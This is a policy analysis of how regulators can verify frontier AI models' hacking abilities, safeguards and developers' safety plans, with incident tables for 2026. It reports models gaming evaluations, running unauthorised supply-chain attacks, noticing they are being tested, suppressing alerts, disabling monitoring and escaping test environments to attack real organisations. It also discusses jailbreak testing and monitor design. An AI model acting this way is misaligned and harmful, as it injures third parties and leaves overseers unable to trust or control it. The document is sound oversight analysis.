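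In June, Bruce Schneier told WIRED that "smaller, cheaper, open-source models" could already match the performance of Mythos and Fable with more sophisticated prompting, sometimes by working together. *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, the article that quotes him, describes no test of this claim. Whether he is right depends a lot on the task, because recognising a flaw in a piece of code that somebody has picked out is far easier than finding it in a large program.

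Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, which are short pieces of code that each do one job, and 10 of them have a serious flaw. A small model recognises 9 of every 10 flawed functions but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. If a researcher shows it only the 10 flawed functions, it finds 9 and appears to match the best models. When it checks the entire program, it flags those 9 and 999 sound functions, so fewer than 1 percent of its reports identify a real flaw.

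Mythos Preview had to do the whole search for the FreeBSD flaw, whereas Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code they already knew was flawed. The signatories of the June letter were probably right that older models could also do what Fable 5 did, but that is weak evidence about whether those models could search all of Linux.

Schneier could reply that a good harness would remove the false alarms, for example by making the model prove each report with a working exploit. This is reasonable, but the model would then have to be good at writing exploits. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench measures this skill directly. Models are given 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, so they don't have to find the flaws themselves. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model they had tested, never achieved the most serious result, which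 is running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Smaller open-weight models would probably do worse than Kimi K3.

These tests used fairly standard harnesses, and a specialist might get more out of Kimi K3, as one did with Opus 4.6 on the FreeBSD flaw. But Mythos is dangerous largely because it doesn't need a specialist. Even 70 cheap attempts won't close the gap if the model has no chance of completing a necessary step.

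So the evidence is against the claim that small models already matched Mythos. Schneier also predicted in the same interview that rival models would match it within months and open-source models slightly later, and that prediction has held up much better.

### Checking a forecast from April

Logan Graham leads the team at Anthropic that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. In April 2026 he told WIRED that people should prepare for a world where the abilities of Mythos Preview "are broadly available in 6, 12, 24 months". Those periods end in October 2026, April 2027 and April 2028.

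Six months was too long an estimate whether "broadly available" means that other developers have such a model or that the public can use one with safeguards. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. For public use with safeguards, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the government's order interrupted access for 19 days, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6 in July.

If it means that anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, six months looks too short. Kimi K3 had not reached that level in July. If the four-to-seven-month lag had held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November, but no result described here shows that one did. An open model seems quite likely to match it within twelve months, since Haigh expects open models as good as Astra, which is better at hacking than Mythos Preview, during 2027.

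Graham was giving a warning rather than a precise forecast, and a range of 6 to 24 months is hard to get wrong. But events in the first eight months fit the early end better than the late end.

### What a head start is worth

The value of a head start for defenders depends on the length of the lag and on how quickly people patch. Suppose trusted partners patch a fixed share of the remaining flaws every month. Then:

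share left = (1 − monthly patch rate)^months

At 10 percent a month, 0.9^4 = 66 percent of the flaws are left after four months and 0.9^7 = 48 percent after seven.

| Flaws patched each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 8% | 72% | 56% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% |

The 8 percent row is a rough upper limit from Anthropic's open-source project. It counts all 532 patches released between 22 May and 2 November as fixes for the roughly 1,500 reported flaws that had no patch in May, and it leaves out any patches that Anthropic missed. Companies can patch their own code much faster.

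Doubling the patch rate from 10 to 20 percent leaves fewer flaws after four months than the slower rate leaves after seven. A government that can't lengthen the lag could therefore do as much good by paying maintainers or lending them engineers.

The calculation assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, that defenders can find all of them with the model they have, that every flaw is equally dangerous, and that owners install each patch on the day it comes out. Changing these assumptions makes the head start less valuable. If owners take a month to install patches, 73 percent of the flaws are still usable after four months and 53 percent after seven. If owners install patches immediately but new code adds flaws equal to 3 percent of the original number every month, 76 percent remain after four months and 63 percent after seven, and the share never falls below 30 percent.

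An attacker usually needs only one way in. A hospital might depend on three programs, each with one serious flaw. If each open flaw has a 10 percent chance of being patched each month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is still open is 96 percent after four months and 86 percent after seven. A head start that fixes half of all flaws can therefore leave most organisations exposed.

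It still helps in ways the formula leaves out. Partners can fix the worst flaws in the most widely used software first, which protects far more people than fixing a random half of the flaws would. A hospital can also use the time to take old machines off the internet, which protects it from flaws nobody has found yet.

### One company or all of them

The months in the formula run from the day defenders get the model until the day someone outside the restriction has an equally good one. For an order against a single company, the period ends when the next company catches up. GPT-5.5 arrived within a month of Mythos Preview. Defenders fixing 10 percent of the flaws a month would have fixed only a tenth by then. After that, the order mostly moves customers to a competitor. An official's claim in June that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos may have been true of the hardest work,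 but an OpenAI model had already completed the same 32-step attack.

A threshold that binds every developer loses much less of its effect when other companies catch up. If OpenAI, Google and Meta reach Anthropic's level, the threshold applies to them too, and it works until a developer beyond its reach catches up. On current evidence, that would probably be a Chinese company with an open-weight model, and US law has little hold over weights published abroad. The rule could therefore gain roughly four to seven months. Strict access rules for all the leading American models might lengthen the lag a little by giving imitators fewer answers to copy.

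When abilities spread this fast, a shared threshold can soon cover many more models. If Congress had set one in April at the level of Mythos Preview, by November it would probably have covered GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheap model that people use for everyday work. Officials would then have to review nearly every leading model or keep raising the threshold. Raising it makes sense once open models have reached the old level, but raising it sooner gives up part of the head start that the threshold was supposed to provide.

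## What a regulator can verify about a model

A capability threshold is useful only if officials can tell which models are above it. Even a correctly tested model can become dangerous if its safeguards fail, the wrong people get access, the company changes it after the test, or someone steals the weights, so a regulator has to check for these problems too. Officials can learn a lot about a model's abilities, and something about its safeguards, by running it. To check who is using it, whether the deployed version is the tested one, and whether the weights are secure, they mostly have to inspect the company's records and computers.

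### Can the model do the dangerous task?

Testers need a version of the model with the safeguards off, because otherwise a refusal can look like a lack of skill. They also need a good harness and a lot of computing power. When the research non-profit METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness.

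If a model completes a hacking task in a test, the tester knows that it can do so under those conditions. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the same model might succeed with a better harness, more attempts or more computing power. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

A model's measured hacking ability depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's testing institute, AISI, tested models on the same short hacking tasks with different limits on tokens. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. If a law set its threshold at 8 hours, the same model would be below it with the small budget and well above it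 with the large one.

Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a fixed token budget tends to underestimate the newest model most. Attackers can easily afford more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security.

Few runs make a score uncertain in both directions. The first version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts. If a model has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

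chance of exactly k successes in 10 = (number of ways to choose k of the 10) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. At a true rate of 6.7 percent, 50 percent of sets of ten attempts would have no successes, 36 percent would have one and 11.5 percent would have two, leaving a 2.5 percent chance of three or more. At a true rate of 65 percent, the chance of three or fewer is also about 2.5 percent.

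By the same method, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 31 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, a much more informative result because it implies a success rate of at least 74 percent on that network.

An attacker may need to succeed only once. Even with a 6.7 percent success rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator deciding whether a model can do the task at all should therefore take 3 successes in 10 attempts seriously, even though the rate is very uncertain.

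The interval reflects only chance variation within one test set-up. It doesn't allow for a better harness, or for real networks being harder or easier than the simulated one. Zero Energy, for example, had none of the cloud services that most organisations now use. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Its result is a lower bound on what the models can do on that kind of network, but not on the harm they would cause.

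### Three measurements of one model

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends enormously on how it scores such attempts:

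| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest of the three estimates for this model is over 20 times the lowest, and METR, the outside evaluator, does not consider any of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had measured and shared.

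METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Cheating is common in hacking tests too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, by taking actions that were prohibited or out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests. It isn't obvious how to score this, because a model that breaks into the test system to get the answer has shown some hacking ability without doing the set task. Somebody has to read what the model did, and a regulator should report the score under each way of counting these cases.

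### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model may also act differently in a test of what it will do without permission if it detects that the situation is artificial. In April 2026, AISI described a test in which it put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to reveal little about its surroundings. The agent inferred the institute's name and a staff member's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in.

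AISI ran into this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. It switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks, gave the model a security test inside a simulation, and counted how often the model attacked software outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

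Some of the results are hard to interpret. Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI considers the main limitation to be simulation awareness, meaning the model's suspicion that it is in a test. We can't tell which way this moved the result, since a model that suspects the targets are fake might attack more freely, while one that suspects it is being watched might hold back. The tests are good evidence that Astra is capable of this behaviour and that it did it more often than the older models in the same simulation, but we can't reliably infer from them how often it would happen on the real internet.

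OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In one simulation, monitoring raised 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That rate is low, at about one flag per 1,600 tasks, but it would produce about 630 flags over a million tasks.

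METR thinks the visible misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol was partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning than its predecessor did, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

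Testers could make their tests more realistic, but this can put other people at risk. In one 2026 evaluation, AISI gave agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI later found that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI gave the models no internet access in Zero Energy, which was safer but gave them another clue that the network was a simulation.

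### Do the safeguards hold?

To test safeguards, officials need the product exactly as customers will get it, skilled people, and plenty of time. The company must also agree not to close their accounts as soon as it notices the attacks. Testers need only one working jailbreak to prove that the safeguards can fail, but they cannot prove that the safeguards will hold, however many attempts fail. If they find a jailbreak, they still have to find out how much dangerous help it unlocks.

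Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none gets through. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^1,000. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, we set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 0.3 percent per attempt. If the true rate were that high, 10,000 attempts would produce about 30 successful jailbreaks on average. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million attempts without a successful jailbreak.

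Even this is optimistic, because real attackers learn from attempts that almost work, so their attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Once somebody finds a jailbreak, they can reuse and share it, so the chance of success can suddenly go from nearly zero to nearly one. The testers' attempts may also be minor variations on a few ideas, in which case 1,000 attempts are much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

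In July 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the centre's team found two flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further work, the team combined the flaws with another kind of attack and got past the protections about half the time. If the team had stopped earlier, it would have wrongly reported that attackers couldn't use the flaws.

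The UK government's figures for jailbreaks are more encouraging, but a new technique can invalidate them. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system it tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

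A regulator can reasonably ask how many hours skilled people spent trying to get past the safeguards, how varied their methods were, and how quickly the company noticed their attempts. It should also repeat the tests after launch, when many more people will be trying to get past the safeguards.

### Who is using it?

To check who uses a model and for what, officials need the company's account records, its identity checks and its logs of customers' requests, because they can't learn this by running the model. They can also apply for access under false identities to see whether the company accepts them.

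The Commerce Department's June order made access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depend on nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check. The company would have needed proof of nationality from every individual user, every employee with access at each corporate customer, and every user of products that customers had built on the models. Officials couldn't have checked compliance from outside either. A complete shutdown was easy for everybody to verify, but it cut off far more people than the order required.

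Two weeks later, officials set terms that allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. These terms were much easier to check, because an organisation has a registered name and signs a contract. But the list doesn't show which employee is using the model, whether a criminal has stolen the account, or what a customer who seems honest plans to do with an exploit. Logs help with all three, though often only after the request.

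Officials can't check eligibility until it is defined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for giving no criteria for "trusted partners". It proposes that the Commerce Department's standards institute publish criteria based on what an organisation does. If a rule admitted maintainers of widely used software, for example, officials could look up whether an organisation qualifies.

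### Is the deployed version the tested one?

A company can change a model's weights, loosen its filters, connect it to new tools or let it use more computation per answer, and any of these changes can make an earlier test out of date. The regulator needs a record of each version and the right to compare that record with the version on sale.

The company could compute a hash of the tested weights file. If the file it deploys has the same hash, the weights are almost certainly identical. But an inspector has to confirm that the company's servers run that file, and even a harmless change to the file produces a different hash. The hash also doesn't cover filters or tools, which are separate from the weights.

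Officials could instead give the publicly available version the same kinds of tasks and compare the results. This method finds large changes but easily misses small ones. Suppose the tested version solved 60 of 100 tasks and the public version solves 55 of another 100 equally difficult tasks. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points, so officials would learn little from a 5-point gap.

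Evaluators often deliberately test a different version of a model from the one released to the public. In the evaluation that led to AISI's incident, the institute had turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability. That set-up is right for this purpose, but officials can't use the result to judge how safe the public product is. They need to test both versions, and the law should specify which later changes require a new test.

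### Are the weights secure?

To check how well a company protects a model from theft, testers need access to its buildings, computers, security logs and staff, and permission to try to break in. They may find a weakness, but even if they fail, a foreign intelligence service with more time might still steal the model, and so might an employee who already has access. The company may not notice a theft, since the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

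Campus Technology reports that OpenAI has said it protects Astra with stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI's description doesn't show that they work. Encryption, for instance, protects stored weights, but the company normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Besides the danger from outsiders, OpenAI plans for the possibility that the model itself will take unauthorised action.

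The American government has begun to offer help with this. Its June memorandum on AI for national security directs the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

If officials test a model on their own copy of the weights, they create another place from which someone can steal them. If they test it through the company's servers, they avoid this risk but have to trust the company to serve the right version.

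### Public, confidential and classified tests

A regulator also has to decide who may see the test. Publishing the tasks lets outsiders find mistakes in them, but it also lets developers train models on them. A high score may then reflect that training more than general ability.

| Kind of test | Who can check it | How easily developers can train towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Public, such as the software tasks in TerminalBench | Anyone with the skill and access to a model | Easily, because they can practise on the tasks themselves |
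| Confidential, with a published method and results | The testers and any outsiders they invite; everyone else can check only the reasoning | Less easily, though they can practise on similar tasks, and may see the real ones if testers use their servers |
| Classified, such as the NSA's test for covered frontier models | Officials and others with clearance | Least easily, unless officials share details |

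Developers are likely to train a model towards a test so that it scores well. But if a high hacking score brings new restrictions, a developer may prefer a low one and could train the model to fail those particular tasks. Keeping the test tasks secret makes it harder to train for either result.

A classified test can include tasks that draw on flaws and methods nobody wants to publish. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public can't comment on the criteria. It also says foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

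The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the work. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, and the government has at most 30 days before a model goes to other partners.

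The Zero Energy test illustrates why outside checks matter. Mathur reports that AISI disclosed the set-up mistake in that test, so readers could treat the result as an attack by someone who already had a foothold inside the network. A classified test could contain the same kind of mistake, and a developer whose launch was blocked because of it might never find out.

A confidential test with a detailed public report seems the best default. Testers could publish old tasks once they replace them, and keep a small classified part for material that would help attackers. The NSA's test appears to be entirely secret, and the risk that developers will train their models to the test doesn't justify that much secrecy.

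### Who does the testing

The American centre is the least funded and least stable of the three main government testers. By October 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now also runs the centre.

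The centre's access depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allow tests before and after release but don't require the government to publish anything. The ChatGPT Agent work shows that its staff can find serious flaws when they have good access.

The centre's independence is less certain. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reports a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear politicians could alter or suppress findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen. Because the centre has stopped publishing its research, outsiders would find it hard to notice any interference.

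The NSA has experience of real attacks that a civilian tester can't easily match, but it hasn't said publicly how many people test models or which developers cooperate. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien warn of gaps in specialist staff across the government and slow security clearances. They propose a reserve of experts who already have clearance, and their colleague Theo Bearman wants qualified outside evaluators to share the work.

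AISI publishes much more than either American body. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It has voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has tested models jointly with the American centre since 2024. It also tests AI companies' internal monitoring systems. But its access depends on the companies' cooperation. Its incident also showed that a well-funded tester can lose control of its experiment.

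Computing is a small part of what this work requires. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price. AISI needed five months to build the network, with help from a security company and the National Cyber Security Centre. If an American agency started building a comparable test only when a developer handed over a model, its 30 days would run out long before the test was ready.

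## What a regulator can verify about a company's plan

Officials who have tested a model still need to know whether its developer keeps its promises. Publishing a risk plan shows only that the plan exists. It doesn't show whether the plan is specific enough for the company to violate, whether the company followed it, or whether following it makes a release acceptably safe.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What publication adds |
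|---|---|---|
| The plan exists | A dated copy | Settles it |
| It is specific enough to break | Readers can describe conduct that would break it, and agree on test cases | Helps, because anyone can try this |
| The company followed it | Test records, logs, sign-offs and accounts from staff | Only a list of what to look for |
| Following it makes release acceptably safe | Tests of the model and safeguards, the record of incidents, and a judgement about acceptable risk | Lets outsiders criticise the reasoning |

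A company may keep its definitions of important terms confidential, or define them only when a case comes up, so outsiders can't always tell how specific its plan is. A regulator can test the wording by giving two auditors the same facts. If only one finds a breach, the wording is too vague.

Regulators will find it hardest to establish that following the plan makes a release safe. Suppose Tarnbrook, the invented developer from earlier sections, has followed its plan through five launches without a serious incident. That record is still compatible with a 45 percent chance of a serious incident at each launch, by the method used earlier for jailbreaks. Officials also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they can't learn that from the company's records.

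### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a month after California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, its published risk plan. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that plan and therefore the law.

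The framework calls for safeguards on high-risk models to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have these in place before the launch. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

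OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about the model as well as the plan's wording. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but also that it has no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Independent testers could narrow the disagreement about the model, but they can't decide what the plan meant. Nathan Calvin of the group Encode read the documents and saw no ambiguity. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, a company that explains an unclear rule on launch day already knows which interpretation allows the launch.

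The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December it had announced no action over the release.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their plans vague, because the state can fine them for breaking those plans. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called an alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets each company choose its plan and change it as needed. In August, OpenAI said SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

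### Rewriting a vague commitment

In November, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Suppose Tarnbrook's plan makes a similar promise:

> We test our most capable models in secure environments with robust monitoring.

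If an agent escapes, Tarnbrook can still say that the environment was secure by the standards of the time. An auditor could check this version, in which the figures are invented:

> Before we run a model above our second cyber threshold with its safeguards off, a team from outside the project spends at least 40 hours trying to reach the internet from the test network. The head of security signs a record that the team failed. During the test, a monitor checks every outgoing connection, and a person reviews every alert within 30 minutes. If an alert isn't reviewed in that time, or if the monitor stops, we end the test within 10 minutes. We keep the logs for two years on a system that neither the model nor the test team can change.

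Suppose the log records an alert at 02:10, its first review at 03:25, and the end of the test at 03:40. Tarnbrook's commitment required it to review the alert by 02:40 or end the test by 02:50. It did neither, so it broke the commitment even if the alert was harmless.

If staff mishandle 2 percent of alerts, an auditor who reads 20 at random has a 33 percent chance of finding a mishandled one. Reading 100 raises the chance to 87 percent. But because the new commitment sets time limits, a simple program can check whether staff met them for every alert in the log.

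The log has to be kept where the model can't tamper with it. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An auditor should therefore look for gaps in the log as well as late reviews.

Tarnbrook's lawyers would probably prefer the old sentence, so a law could require each commitment to include a measurable trigger, a deadline and a responsible person, and treat a plan without them as a violation. Even the new commitment could fail to keep people safe, for example if the model escaped by a route the monitor didn't cover.

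### Documents, logs and people

A regulator can start by reviewing old versions of the plan, test reports, launch approvals and the minutes of safety meetings. Taxpayers pay for this review, and officials see only what the company hands over unless a court orders it to disclose more.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI answered with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

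The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 53 is meant to punish that kind of failure when the policy is part of a published plan, but the complaint's cover cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. No court has ruled on the claims. If the case continues, each side can demand the other's records in discovery. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

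The fines might be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, less than the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A court might count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

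Logs are usually the best evidence of whether a company followed a rule about monitoring or access, because computers record events as they happen. The company pays to keep them. They often contain customers' data, so an auditor may have to read them on the company's premises and publish only totals. Logs help only if somebody reads them. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment.

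Interviews can reveal why someone skipped a step, which logs rarely record. METR proposes to investigate incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Employees may still be guarded if their employer invited the interviewer.

Whistleblowers can contact officials without the company's permission, but they normally do so unpaid and at some risk to their careers, and each sees only part of the company. They can give officials information in confidence, but publishing internal documents may get them sued. Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If no one at a company comes forward, a regulator can't tell whether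 staff have seen no problems or are afraid to report them.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The terms they have since agreed differ a lot from each other and from older kinds of review.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may see | What the public gets |
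|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit under Illinois law, from 2028 | Unredacted documents | A summary and a redacted report, which the developer publishes |
| METR's review of several companies, February to March 2026 | Their most capable internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | A report, after each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose |
| SecureBio's reviews at Anthropic | Material for a narrow question | Results, if Anthropic gives permission |
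| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Assessments that Anthropic can't block, with limited redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was entity-based, meaning it examined each company's internal use of AI rather than a particular release. METR's later agreement with Anthropic gives it more freedom. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly say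 what kind of material it had to remove and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that each gets the access its own evaluation needs, which is less than the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction matters most when an employee says that managers ignored the plan, because there may be no document to prove it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

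Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company, but a consulting firm can have a large financial interest in the company without owning shares. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. This would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but a non-profit that wants to be invited back would still have a reason to soften its criticism.

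Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, uses the same comparison to criticize Anthropic's arrangement. Large banks get teams of examiners and rotating staff, while six people can review only a small part of what a leading AI company does. Bank examiners also work for a government, so a bank can't end the arrangement when it becomes awkward. A court could make outside oversight mandatory for OpenAI. Florida's attorney general has asked one to stop the company's frontier work unless it has third-party oversight, among other conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

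Unlike an Illinois auditor, Apollo checks whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would catch them. Officials also need compliance audits, because a company can violate a good plan without anything going wrong.

### How quickly companies disclosed incidents in 2026

The dates of an incident can show whether a company was slow to notice it or slow to tell anyone. Some of the best-known incidents of 2026 have enough public dates for a rough comparison.

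| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after a warning from Hugging Face | 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian government health statistics portal | June | After the Hugging Face attack, according to California's complaint | After mid-July |
| Claude models break into three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
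| OpenAI agents interact unexpectedly with US government websites | Summer | During a later review | Late September |
| An OpenAI agent gets past a network filter during training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after the attack ended, and announced this one day later. A stricter disclosure deadline would have saved at most a day, while better monitoring could have saved a week and perhaps prevented the attack. The quick announcement is weak evidence of openness, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

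The Australian break-in is more worrying because nobody seems to have noticed it for at least about two weeks. Three to four months passed between the earliest break-in during Anthropic's tests and the public statement. How much of that delay counts against Anthropic's openness depends on when the company found out, so a regulator should require companies to report when they discovered an event as well as when it happened.

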